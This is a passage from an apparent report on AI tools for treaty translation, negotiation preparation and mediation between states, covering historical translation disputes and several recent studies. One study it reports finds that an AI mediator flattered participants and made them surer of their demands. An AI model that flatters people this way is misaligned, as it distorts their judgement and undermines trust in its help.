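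The rest of Suzuki's statement makes this hard to believe. He called the declaration a rehash of an earlier one and said Japan would "resolutely fight for the successful conclusion of this war". Even if he was only withholding comment, he was still promising to fight on. Naimushin (2021), in *Hiroshima, Mokusatsu and Alleged Mistranslations*, likewise objects that the theory takes one word out of its context. Japan's leaders hoped the Soviet Union would broker a deal. Stars and Stripes, the American military newspaper, reports the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa's view that they might have given up that hope if Stalin had publicly backed the Allied demand. A better translation would not have given either side any information it needed.

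The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 242 (1967)* in November 1967, five months after Israel had occupied the West Bank, East Jerusalem, the Gaza Strip, Sinai and the Golan Heights. In the English text, its principles for peace include the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text has *des territoires occupés*, which most naturally means "from *the* territories occupied". Some people argue from the English that Israel may keep some of the land. Their opponents often cite the French in reply, as Palquest, an encyclopedia of the Palestine question, explains.

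The English wording of Resolution 242 was the product of hard bargaining, though it looks like a translator's slip. McHugo (2002), in *Resolution 242*, argues that the resolution requires full withdrawal, but his account shows how contested the words "the" and "all" were. Israel's UN ambassador said that Lord Caradon, the British diplomat who drafted the text, tried to insert "the" before "territories" but backed down under American and Israeli pressure. Israeli sources say that President Johnson rebuffed a Soviet request to add "all". Meanwhile, Caradon assured Arab diplomats that the phrase covered all the territories. At the meeting that adopted the resolution, the French delegate pointed out that the French text was unambiguous.

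The governments knew that the English and French texts of Security Council Resolution 242 differed. A translator who made them match would have had to choose a side, and the other side would probably have rejected the text, so a better translation might well have kept the Council from adopting the resolution. The vague version was also of some use. Egypt and Israel referred to it in their 1979 peace treaty, in which Israel agreed to withdraw from Sinai. Each camp has since cited that treaty as proof of its own reading of the resolution.

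The Treaty of Waitangi is the only one of the three cases in which a better translation would probably have changed the agreement. According to Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, the missionary Henry Williams had one night in February 1840 to translate the British draft into Māori, with help from his 21-year-old son. In the English text, Māori leaders gave Queen Victoria "all the rights and powers of sovereignty". In the Māori text, they gave her *te kawanatanga katoa*, which NZHistory, a government history site, translates as complete government, and they kept their *rangatiratanga*, or chiefly authority. *Dame Anne Salmond on Treaty referendum* (Salmond, 2023) points out that almost everywhere, the chiefs discussed and signed the Māori text rather than the English one.

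Williams could have used stronger words. Five years earlier, when he translated a declaration of independence for the chiefs, he used *kingitanga* (kingship) and *mana* for sovereign power. If he had used them again, the chiefs would have seen that they were giving up far more, and many might have refused to sign.

Historians disagree about how much the Māori and English texts of the Treaty of Waitangi differ. Ruth Ross argued in 1972 that the Māori text was authoritative, if either was, and attributed the conflict between the two to mistranslation. In *There's no clash between Te Tiriti and the Treaty*, Fletcher argues that the texts can be reconciled, because the British officials behind the English one expected Māori to go on governing themselves under the Crown. But Fletcher studied only the British side, not the Māori text or how the chiefs understood it. According to NZHistory, Williams's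 spoken explanation may have mattered more to the chiefs than the wording.

Even perfect wording would not have protected the chiefs for long. By Fletcher's account, settlers outnumbered Māori by 1858, and legislators repeatedly found ways to help settlers get Māori land. This is much like the commitment problem Powell describes. The two texts still matter in law, however. The Waitangi Tribunal inquires into Māori claims, and its *Meaning of the treaty* explains that a 1975 act requires it to decide the issues raised by the differences between the texts.

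### Disputed territory, in two languages

Delegations will also ask language models for background on a dispute, and the answer can depend on the language of the question. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) asked several models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using English and the claimants' languages, 49 languages in all. GPT-4 named the country that controls the territory 76.9 percent of the time when asked in that country's language, and 63.2 percent of the time when asked in the rival claimants' languages. For Crimea, it named Russia when the question was in Russian and Ukraine when the question was in Ukrainian.

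Telling GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper halved the gap, and it then assigned Crimea to Ukraine in both languages. But the prompt also created new disagreements, so an instruction to be neutral is evidently not enough to make answers consistent across languages. With the plain question, GPT-4 had assigned the Golan Heights to Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic. As a peacekeeper, it assigned them to Israel in Hebrew and to Syria in Arabic.

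Models newer than GPT-4 also give different answers in different languages. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. He subtracted the models' average agreement with the ten pro-Ukrainian statements from their average agreement with the ten pro-Russian ones, giving a score from −100 to 100. The score was −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, whereas GPT-4 flatly contradicted itself on Crimea, but 25 points is still a large difference for a change of language alone. Chupilkin suspects that wartime propaganda in the training text is one cause, though he didn't trace the difference to it.

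If a model's answers favor different sides in different languages, two delegations that each consult it in their own language could both conclude that a neutral machine had backed their case, and each would then expect the other to give way. An easy remedy is to ask the same question in both languages and compare the answers. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for the Aegean islands, using prompts in Turkish and Greek and translating the replies into English. It also helps to include a question that should not divide the two countries. *Same question, different history* (2026) examines 21 international disputes over who invented something, and adds magnetic resonance imaging as a control because the dispute over credit for it is not between nations.

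### A checker for parallel texts

For treaty work, a tool that compares two finished texts may be more useful than a better translator. A small team could build one from an existing language model and a ministry's own list of legal terms. It would work in five steps:

1. Split both texts into clauses and match them up.
2. For each clause, extract who has to act, whether they must or may, what they have to do, how much of it, and on what conditions.
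3. Flag every point where the two versions differ.
4. For each flag, write out both readings in plain words, with a literal back-translation and the passages that support each.
5. Pass the file to a human linguist, who marks the difference as a mistake, a quirk of grammar, or something the parties may have intended.

Resolution 242's withdrawal clause makes a good trial. *Security Council Resolution 242 at Twenty Five* gives the French wording, and the first three steps would produce something like this:

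| Part of the clause | English | French | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Withdrawal | *retrait* | None |
| Whose forces | of Israel armed forces | *des forces armées israéliennes* | Definite article in French only |
| From where | from territories | *des territoires* | Definite article in French only |
| Which territories | occupied in the recent conflict | *occupés lors du récent conflit* | None |

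*Des* here is a contraction of *de* and *les*, meaning "from the" or "of the". An indefinite "from territories" would normally be *de territoires*. But the checker also flags this difference in "Israel armed forces", where it is harmless because nobody thinks the phrase means only some of the forces. French often needs an article where English omits it, so the linguist should be careful with the flag on "territories", because *des* alone doesn't prove that the two texts differ in scope.

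For the second flag, the tool would set out the case for each reading. McHugo supplies most of the evidence for full withdrawal. A sign that requires dogs to be on a lead "near ponds in the park" applies to all the ponds, even without the word "all". The resolution also omits "all" when it mentions "international waterways in the area", and its preamble emphasises that acquiring territory by war is inadmissible. By McHugo's count, ten of the Council's fifteen members said on the record that Israel had no right to acquire any of the land. Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, tried unsuccessfully to get "in the recent conflict" removed, complaining that it made the clause "a mathematically precise formula for restoring the June 4 Map".

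But Israel and the United States worked to keep "the" and "all" out, which suggests they thought the words mattered. The resolution also refers to "secure and recognized boundaries", and Lapidoth (2011) reads it as a set of guidelines for negotiating those boundaries. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador in 1967, later wrote that he considered the text ambiguous. There may also be more than two readings. In *Conceived in Law*, Lynk distinguishes the view that the resolution allows minor border changes from the view that it lets Israel keep some of the conquered land.

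The document is a Security Council resolution. McHugo cites the lawyer Michael Wood, who advises giving less weight to fine points of wording in resolutions and more to the circumstances in which the Council adopted them. If the document were a treaty, Article 33 would probably favour full withdrawal, because the English can mean that and the French can hardly mean anything else. The checker can put all this on one page for the linguist, but it should not issue a verdict, and it should certainly not offer to "correct" either text.

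A tool that flags translation errors will also be less reliable than it looks. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds that on some tasks models agree with human annotators about as well as the humans agree with each other, but agreement is often low in both cases and varies a good deal by language pair and subject. Reliability also depends on the direction of translation. *EviSI* (2026) presents a model-based evaluator that verifies each error before counting it. Its rankings of interpreting systems had an average correlation with human rankings of 0.71 from English to Chinese, but only 0.47 from Chinese to English. A ministry could test a tool on its own language pairs by planting changes in old treaties, such as "may" for "shall", and counting how many the tool finds. It should also count false alarms, because linguists who get too many will soon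 stop reading the flags.

Some pairs will defeat the method. Russian has no articles, so a Russian text of the withdrawal clause offers nothing to set against "the".

### Noticing the failures

When a translation tool flattens differences in tone, the error is hard to spot because the translation reads well. One test is to have the tool translate ten refusals from past talks, ranging from a polite delay to a flat no, and ask readers who haven't seen the originals to rank the translations by firmness. If they can't tell the third-mildest refusal from the eighth, the tool is flattening the tone.

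Checking whether a translation has lost an ambiguity requires a lawyer from each side, who reads only the translation and writes down what it would oblige their government to do. If the original allowed two readings and both lawyers find the same one, the tool has settled a question that the negotiators left open. Sometimes this is unavoidable, as when a translator putting "from territories" into French has to write either *des* or *de*. The tool should then warn the user before anyone sees the draft.

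Cultural advice is riskier still, because a stereotype can sound like expertise. Suppose a tool explains that officials from a certain country never say no directly, so their "we will consider it" is a refusal. A tester can give the tool the same sentence but change the speaker's nationality. If the explanation changes and the tool cites nothing the official has said or done, it is relying on a generalization about the country. The mokusatsu story has some of the same appeal, since it attributes a decision about war to the mystery of one Japanese word.

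Leaks are the hardest problem to notice afterwards. Once someone has pasted a draft into an outside service, the ministry can't see who reads it, and a counterpart who learns the ministry's reservation point won't reveal that they know it. Network logs can show that text has left the building, but not where it went next. Ministries should preferably run the tool on their own machines and test it with the outside connection cut. If it stops working, it was sending text somewhere. Running the tool locally may mean accepting a weaker system. A paper at the Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation (2026) describes a trade-off between translation quality and control over the data. A ministry can reasonably choose quality for a public speech, but a clumsier translation on its own machines is safer for a draft that contains its fallback position.

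## Tools that help one side prepare

Before talks open, a delegation has to work out who will take part, what each party wants and what limits it faces. Its staff read old treaties and statements, draft proposals, guess how the other side will respond, and look for weaknesses in their own position. They also have to agree on a mandate with ministers. Preparation tools help with parts of this work, and a ministry can adopt one without the other side's permission.

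### Who wants what

Large conferences produce more documents than a small delegation can read. According to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), the talks on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics involved 193 countries and 55,000 comments. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who worked on the talks, wished she had had more AI help mapping countries' positions.

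Two free German tools now do this kind of mapping. The development agency GIZ built NegotiateAI for the UN talks on a plastics treaty. GIZ's *Negotiate more effectively with AI* points out that some countries send only two people to those talks, while other delegations have dozens to do the reading. NegotiateAI lets users ask questions in several languages, compare countries' positions, follow changes in the draft treaty and look for possible allies. NegotiateCOP, which German ministries launched at the COP30 climate conference in November 2025, covers thousands of climate documents. It also identifies countries' "red lines", according to *Small delegations, big impact*, an article from Germany's development ministry (BMZ).

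*Building an Open Source RAG System for the United Nations Negotiations* describes how NegotiateAI uses retrieval. The software searches a chosen set of documents for passages relevant to the user's question, and a language model writes an answer from those passages. This makes invented answers less likely and lets the user check the originals. But a red line in a public submission is the limit a country wants others to believe it has, and its real reservation point may differ.

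A country's voting record is another clue to its position. In a project with the German Foreign Office, described in *Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence*, Stanzel and Voelsen (2022) tried to predict votes on a Russian-led UN resolution to start work on a new cybercrime convention. Germany opposed the resolution. A milder version had passed by 94 votes to 59 in 2018, and Germany's side needed to know which states might change their vote in 2019.

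The researchers trained a model on earlier votes on recurring human rights resolutions and on facts such as each state's type of government and its memberships in international organisations. The model's output was a list of 37 states likely to change their vote. The researchers removed the United States, Canada and South Korea as obviously wrong. Of the remaining 34, 21 changed their vote and 13 did not. The model missed 19 others that changed theirs. About a fifth of all UN members changed their vote, so the list was roughly three times as accurate as picking states at random. It is not known whether the list was better than one experienced diplomats would have written.

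Winning over the ten "yes" voters on the list would not have been enough to defeat the resolution in the 2018 vote, although Stanzel and Voelsen suggest it would have made defeat possible. Even if those ten had voted no, along with the twelve states on the list that abstained or did not vote, the resolution would still have passed by 84 to 81. The list also did not include anything about what might persuade any of these states.

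Newer designs do more of the routine work unprompted. The Belfer Center team plans research agents that work on their own, with a separate step to check sources. *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, describes an agent that scans media in several languages and delivers a briefing at seven every morning.

### Precedents and drafts

The CSIS Futures Lab has published a detailed example of searching past treaties to draft a new one. For CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, the researchers loaded 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 into a retrieval system, together with 79 news articles about possible talks between Russia and Ukraine. They then asked a language model four kinds of question, in this order:

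1. What do past peace agreements have in common?
2. What are the main issues in the articles on Ukraine?
3. What could block a deal?
4. What would a minimal, a moderate and an ambitious agreement look like?

The answers to the first three were sensible but would not have surprised a specialist. They focused on territory, security guarantees, monitoring and hardliners at home. CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* later compared a model's responses with surveys of experts, and both included the view that Ukraine must avoid legal recognition of Russia's hold on occupied land. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because models learn partly from what experts write.

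The draft deals were worse. The "minimalist" one was short but required an enormous concession from Russia, which would withdraw its forces from Ukraine for no obvious benefit. The ambitious draft included a mutual defence pact between Russia and Ukraine. When the researchers asked for a version more favourable to Ukraine, the model produced one in which Ukraine stayed non-aligned but could join NATO later, which CSIS itself found inconsistent. It is also a problem that a text can be tilted this easily. Treaties and news articles don't reveal either side's reservation point, so the model could not check whether any draft fell inside the bargaining range.

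Models do better with routine documents. In Comment Central's *AI shows promise as a tool for diplomacy*, former Swiss state secretary Michael Ambühl describes a study for the Swiss foreign ministry. GPT-4 wrote a cooperation charter for the Arab Gulf states, Iran and Iraq that was more detailed than a human draft but less creative, and combining the two drafts produced a good text. When the team asked GPT-4 for a new way to settle disputes between Switzerland and the EU, it only repeated the ideas they had given it. Today's models are far stronger and might come up with new ones.

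An older experiment suggests that a delegation's problem is not always a lack of new ideas. In 1931, Germany and Austria tried to form a customs union. France opposed it, and the plan collapsed after Austria's banks needed French money. Stanzel and Voelsen asked whether AI could have helped the German side find a better strategy. At their request, the German company Aleph Alpha gave its language model a few sentences summarising an instruction to Germany's ambassador in Paris. The model wrote five continuations. One absurdly had Germany shutting Austria out of the union. Another had Germany bring in Czechoslovakia, France's ally, an option the researchers found interesting because it had played little part in German strategy.

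But Stanzel and Voelsen also cite a February 1931 memo in which a German official, Gerhard Köpke, suggested offering France and Czechoslovakia equal membership. So the idea was already in the foreign ministry's files, but nobody had pursued it.

### Options instead of advice

Humanitarian negotiators bargain with armed groups and local authorities for access to people who need aid. Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, interviewed 14 of them and then watched 18 others prepare for a negotiation. Each of the 18 spent about 20 minutes on a real, anonymised case using ordinary ChatGPT, then 20 minutes on another case using a tool the researchers had built on GPT-4o.

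The custom tool first summarises the case file, then lists facts and norms the parties agree on, and then separates the issues. For each issue, it arranges possible outcomes along a line and marks two limits for each side. The *bottom line* is where that side would walk away, which is much the same as a reservation point. The *red line* is where a concession would break a core principle or carry an unacceptable risk. Clicking on an outcome opens an editable table of its risks, such as those to field staff, local communities and the relationship with the counterpart.

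Ten of the 18 participants pasted the whole case file into ChatGPT and hoped for an answer in one go. They could get a strategy this way, but several did not want one. "When it says prioritize and avoid, that's up to me to decide," one objected. In a hostage case, ChatGPT gave low priority to rescuing the kidnapped workers. Participants preferred the custom tool because it offered options with their risks and left the choice to them.

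Nobody measured whether the plans were any better. Every participant used ChatGPT first, so practice may explain some of the preference, and they may have been polite because the team that built the tool was present. The preference still makes sense, because a negotiator may have good reason to take a risk against a model's advice and will have to answer for the result either way. Participants were fairly relaxed about factual errors because they already check information with colleagues. They worried more about novices, who might not notice them.

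### Building a simulated counterpart

Some researchers want delegations to practise against a simulation of the other side. In *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, Slunkin (2025) proposes training language-model agents on a counterpart's negotiating style, past positions and official rhetoric, which he thinks could eventually produce a "virtual twin" of an individual negotiator. The CIA is already simulating foreign leaders, according to Techno-Science's *With AI, the CIA creates doubles of foreign leaders*. In *AI and the Future of Mediation*, written after a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds recommend starting with a narrow pilot of a scenario simulator.

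A small team could build a simple version from an existing model:

1. Collect the counterpart's speeches, votes, treaties and any accounts of earlier talks, with dates.
2. Write a brief for the role, covering the official's goals, superiors, disagreement outcome and reservation point.
3. Connect the model to the documents through retrieval, or train it further on them, so that it argues in the official's terms.
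4. Send it proposals and ask for a reply with reasons. Repeat each one several times, because the replies will vary.
5. Try it on a past negotiation that the team kept out of the documents.

The second step is the hardest because the other side hides its reservation point. If the team leaves that point out of the brief, the model will infer one from the documents. Many of these are public statements that the other side wrote to influence its opponents, so adding more of them may not help.

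In the earlier territory example, B would let A have up to 0.75 of the land. Suppose B's ministers bluff, insisting in every speech that A will never get more than 0.55. A simulated B built from those speeches will refuse 0.6. If A's parliament won't ratify anything below 0.6, A's delegation may conclude that no deal is possible and stay home, although any split from 0.6 to 0.75 would have worked.

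The German files on the customs union show how far such deception can go. In 1930, the foreign minister wrote that unification with Austria was Germany's most important foreign-policy task. His officials planned to wrap the project "in a pan-European cloak", and he told his own cabinet only that he would discuss "pan-European and related economic matters" in Vienna. French diplomats rightly disbelieved Germany's public statements, but a French simulation built on those statements would have shown a country keen on European economic cooperation.

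Secret reports would help, but a ministry's archive mostly records how its own diplomats saw the other side. ADST's *Negot[AI]tor*, a tool in testing, has the same limitation because it draws on American diplomats' oral histories and the State Department's published historical records. Closed governments also leave less material to learn from.

Results also depend on the choice of model. WBGO's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* reports that CSIS researchers tested eight models on crisis scenarios. GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17 percent of them, while Llama, Qwen2 and Gemini favoured escalation much more often, in up to 45 percent. The models also tended to recommend tougher policies to an imaginary American, British or French diplomat than to a Russian or Chinese one. Those versions are now old, but a delegation should still rehearse against more than one model,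 or it may mistake one model's tendencies for the other side's.

Slunkin imagines two AI agents simulating thousands of negotiations and reporting that a certain package raises the chance of a deal by 34 percent. That figure would apply only to the simulated talks. If the agents start from the wrong reservation points, running more simulations only makes the wrong estimate look more precise.

A simulated counterpart is more useful for predicting arguments than for finding the other side's limits. It can raise objections a delegation has forgotten or react to a phrase in a draft. To explore terms, a delegation should run several versions with different briefs: one that means what it says in public, one that is bluffing and one that is under political pressure at home. If a proposal works with only one version, the delegation knows which assumption the proposal depends on.

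### Attacking one's own proposal

Red-teaming means looking for faults in a plan as an opponent would. This is easier for a model, because an objection can be useful even if the real counterpart would never raise it. CSIS asked its model about obstacles and possible saboteurs before asking for draft deals, partly to counter the researchers' tendency to look for evidence that a deal would work.

The questions should be specific. Who could block this clause? What could the other side do that obeys the wording but defeats the purpose? Who is outside the talks but could stop the deal? Germany and Austria could have used the last question in early 1930. They expected other states to resist, but Stanzel and Voelsen judge that they needed to deal with this resistance earlier. A model will produce objections to even a good plan, so someone still has to decide which ones matter.

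### A procedure for using the tools

Pozniak and Sania recommend splitting foreign-policy work into narrow tasks that people can check separately and then put back together themselves. For a delegation, that might mean the following:

1. Ask narrow questions, such as which states opposed a clause last year, before asking anything about strategy.
2. Attach a source passage to every claim and have someone open it. If there is no source, label the claim as the model's guess.
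3. Record who produced each source and what they wanted from it.
4. Mark how certain each claim is, and tell the tool to list what is missing. Ma and colleagues' participants found that ChatGPT sounded sure of itself and did not point out gaps. One got it to ask questions, but only with explicit instructions and smaller tasks.
5. Make one named official responsible for each judgement, and have them write down their own view before they see the tool's.
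6. After each round of talks, compare the predictions with what happened and correct the file.

Stanzel and Voelsen likewise warn against delegating political value judgements to an AI system.

A delegation needs to protect both its files and the questions it asks an AI tool, since the questions reveal what it is worried about. NegotiateCOP works with public documents and doesn't store users' queries. Ma and colleagues found that negotiators grew less careful about what they entered into commercial chatbots as they got used to them, so a ministry should not rely on its staff to stay cautious.

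For a French delegation in the spring of 1931, part of such a file might have looked like this:

| Claim | Source | Kind of evidence | Confidence | Responsible official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Austria plan to negotiate a customs union | Their ambassadors' joint statement | Admission | High | Ambassador in Vienna |
| Other states will be free to join | The same statement | Promise from an interested party | Low | Head of trade policy |
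| Austria would drop the plan in return for a loan | None | Model's guess | Unknown | Foreign minister |

The guess would have been right. By June, France was making its banks' help conditional on Austria promising not to change its international status, and in September Austria and Germany gave up the project. A delegation should therefore keep guesses like this in the file, labelled as guesses, and have someone check whether they are true.

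## Tools that mediate between the sides

Even a well-prepared delegation sees the dispute from only one side. A mediation tool receives information from every side, so it may find common ground that none of them knows about, although any of them can lie to it.

### From interviews to a draft

Forethought's sketch of fast facilitation sets out how such a tool might work. It is meant for groups of 3 to 300 people, who take part at times that suit them:

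1. The tool reads written background on the decision.
2. It interviews each participant briefly and in private.
3. It maps the main considerations and the points of agreement and disagreement, doing extra research where needed.
4. It works out whose further input would change the map most.
5. It writes a summary for sharing and asks the key people for comments.
6. It proposes a joint statement or a next step. Participants approve it or complain, and the tool revises it, with more rounds for more important decisions.

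Suppose two states share a river, and the upstream one is about to fill a new dam. Each state talks to the tool in private. The upstream state says it wants the dam full within four years, and the downstream state says it fears losing water in summer. The tool maps these aims and finds a conflict only over summer, so its first draft lets the dam fill in winter. The downstream state objects that this would hurt it after a dry winter, so the tool adds a minimum flow to the second draft. Because the tool wrote the first draft, neither state had to make the first offer, which can look weak.

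Forethought thinks the technology is fairly feasible, though it is unsure whether current models can accurately map a discussion that is still going on.

### The Habermas Machine

An early version of this loop, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, dates from 2024. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people debating under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 UK residents on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

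In groups of about five, each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The software used these predictions to run a simulated election, then showed the group the top drafts. The members ranked these drafts themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked a set of revised statements. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

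The researchers compared the machine with people by making one member of each of 75 groups the mediator and offering that member a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were amateurs with some training, and this comparison did not include the criticism round. The machine's statements were also longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

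Participants preferred the statement revised in response to their criticism to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it because they had worked on it, so the researchers had 50 more groups write criticisms and then rank drafts that either used or ignored them. The groups still ranked the drafts that used their criticisms higher.

Opinions also moved closer together. The majority's lead over the minority within a group grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the proportion of groups in full agreement rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge. But groups converged in much the same way when a human mediator's statement won, so the private mediation may have contributed more to the convergence than the use of AI.

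Later work has mostly examined the method's limits. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays an objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas never meant discussion to aim at consensus. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on the debate system from the Seoul workshop, points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that in large groups, a system that seeks approval may produce short, bland statements. According to *Re-Programming Peace* (Mathen and Sharma, 2025), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, nobody had yet used the machine in a conflict zone.

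### An angry buyer and three roommates

A dispute in which people want things from each other is closer to bargaining than a debate about the voting age. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people each play an online seller in a dispute with a customer over a basketball jersey. The two sides could negotiate over a refund, two hostile reviews and apologies. Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues to show what mattered most to them. An AI system, GPT-4o, always played the buyer and had fixed priorities, including 57 points for the refund.

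The researchers randomly assigned sellers to an AI mediator built on GPT-5, a human mediator recruited online, or no mediator. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. Its suggestions were also more specific. In one dispute, it proposed a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for shipping, with both sides updating their reviews. One human mediator said only that both sides would have to compromise.

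| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without a deal | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | – |

The differences in the number of disputes that ended without a deal could easily be chance (p = 0.53). Hale and Gratch added up the buyer's and seller's points, counting a failed negotiation as zero. The more the two sides' priorities differed, the better the AI mediator did compared with the human ones. Its advantage in joint points grew by about 0.37 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra difference, which is just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The effect was clearer for the seller's points (0.39, p = 0.04) than for the buyer's (0.27, p = 0.16).

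The trial gives some evidence that an AI mediator finds more joint gain than an untrained person when there is a lot to find. It doesn't show that the AI mediator was better than no mediator, because the analysis of joint points left out disputes without one. Both kinds of mediator could also see how each side had divided its points, which is information that parties hide in diplomacy.

The negative emotion score for the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI mediator stepped in, while the human mediators made no significant difference. However, another language model assigned these scores. Its ratings matched those of human raters moderately well for anger but not at all for fear, and the negative score includes both.

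*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) presents a system for the stage before the parties meet, which mediators often skip because of time and cost. The system uses GPT-4o in four modules. One infers a party's priorities and mood, another interviews that party, a critic checks each message before it is sent, and the last writes a report for a human mediator. The interviewer asks about preferences, priorities and the other side's point of view, but is not allowed to offer solutions.

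In the first study, 38 students prepared for an argument with two fictional roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to the system for 8 to 10 minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 out of 5 with the system and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professional. The system inferred what the students wanted more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professionals.

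The system also flattered the students. About 37 percent of its messages contained affirmation, roughly twice the professionals' rate. Students who had talked to the system then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had seen a professional rated them as less important. This is worrying for a mediation tool because a delegation that leaves its interview surer of its demands is harder to satisfy. The critic had caught almost none of the flattery because each message looked fine on its own. With stricter instructions, the rate of affirmation fell to 17 percent in a second study of 22 students, but their trust no longer rose significantly.

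No roommates ever negotiated in either study, so nobody knows whether the preparation led to better deals.

### What changes when the parties are states

The people in these trials spoke for themselves, but a delegate speaks for a government, so a change in the delegate's own opinion matters much less. A delegate who comes to see the other side's point still has to follow instructions, and the government may replace a delegate who seems too persuaded. A tool for states should therefore ask each delegation what its ministers and parliament would accept, and give the delegation time to consult them between drafts.

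States can also refuse to sign. The Habermas Machine picks the statement that would win an election, which makes sense for citizens who accept being outvoted. With two states, the vote is tied whenever they prefer different drafts. With more states, the winning draft may be one that an essential party considers worse than no deal. Tessler and colleagues mention that a predecessor of the machine was tried with a rule based only on the most dissatisfied participant's view. That rule is closer to diplomacy, but the draft it selects can still fall outside the bargaining range.

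The biggest difference between the Habermas Machine experiments and international bargaining is that states have much more to gain by lying. Participants in the experiments had little reason to misstate their views, and Tessler and colleagues say that users must be prepared to contribute in good faith. In the earlier territory example, A would accept any share from 0.5 up, and B would let A have up to 0.75. Suppose a mediation tool asks both for their limits and proposes the midpoint. If both are honest, A gets 0.625. If A claims that it needs at least 0.65, the midpoint rises to 0.70. If B also lies and claims that it can concede at most 0.6, the two limits no longer overlap, and the tool reports that no deal exists.

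Forethought says impossibility theorems guarantee that a side will sometimes gain by misleading a neutral mediator, unless the system gives up many good deals. It suggests aiming for a system in which lying rarely helps, or in which it is hard to tell when lying would help. Builders might start with a tool that, instead of asking for reservation points, puts a complete proposal to both sides and reveals their answers only if both accept. A side could still refuse an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one, but accepting one would not expose its limit.

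Fey and Ramsay's result about secret resolve applies to software as much as to human mediators. Mediation tools look more promising where many governments want an agreed text and the difficulty is finding wording that suits them. Tessler and colleagues suggest handling large numbers of people in layers. For example, 1,000 people could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and once each table had agreed on a statement, the system would look for agreement among groups of tables. A conference of 193 states could do much the same with its regional groups, though nobody has tried this with delegates acting on government instructions.

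### What peace mediators ask for

Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025) draws on roundtables at which experienced mediators and officials met people from technology companies. Most of its proposals are modest. Mediators would like a searchable store of past agreements to consult when drafting a clause, help mapping the factions within each side, and neutral wording that the parties can use as a starting point. In Cyprus, the records of 60 years of negotiations have become too unwieldy to use, which makes it easier for myths to arise about what the sides agreed in earlier talks. A database open to both sides could settle arguments about this.

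Some mediators already use software to consult the public. According to Mathen and Sharma, the UN has run digital dialogues in Libya and Yemen, using software that processes thousands of answers at once and shows how views differ by language, ethnicity and gender. This resembles the mapping step in Forethought's loop, except that the participants are citizens and the map goes to human mediators.

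Dialogue Action warns that moving too fast can produce an agreement that the parties cannot persuade their constituents to accept, and that if the agreement then collapses, it can cause more mistrust and violence. It also says that giving the parties an "optimal" solution from outside rarely helps, because they need to develop their own. This advice is in tension with Hale and Gratch's result, since their AI mediator stood out most for its frequent suggestions.

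Private interviews also have a drawback, because the sides do not talk to each other. Dialogue Action argues that when enemies exchange views in person, the exchange builds the relationship that a settlement will depend on. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the participants never spoke to each other. Tessler and colleagues accept that this may lose trust and empathy, which conflict resolution may need more than a good text. Goodwill between two delegates will not solve a commitment problem, but after a ceasefire it helps if commanders on each side know whom to call about a stray shell.

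### Choices for a builder

A mediation tool can work before a bargaining session or during it, and working beforehand is the safer place to start. There is time to check the tool's output, and a human mediator can read its report before anyone acts on it. The tool can also interview all the parties in parallel, but if each interview stays separate, as in Bergen and Kraus's system, it can't spot trades that depend on knowing what the other side wants. During a session, a tool can react to a quarrel as it happens, but both sides see its mistakes immediately. It also has to respond quickly, so Hale and Gratch used a small, fast model to decide when to intervene and a larger one to write the message.

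Both 2026 trials relied mainly on text. Text suits proposals because a delegation can check the wording and send it home. People may say more in a spoken interview, but speech recognition makes errors, so the delegate should confirm a written summary before the tool uses it.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human mediator could edit the machine's drafts, or that the machine could mediate alone when no human is available. The first arrangement seems clearly better for disputes between states. Dialogue Action notes that talks sometimes advance because a mediator withholds something or tells only part of the truth, which people may tolerate from a person but not from a machine. A human can also hold back a promising trade-off until the parties are ready to hear it. Mathen and Sharma warn that negotiators may start treating the software's suggestions as authoritative, so mediators, like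 delegations, should write down their own ideas before seeing the software's.

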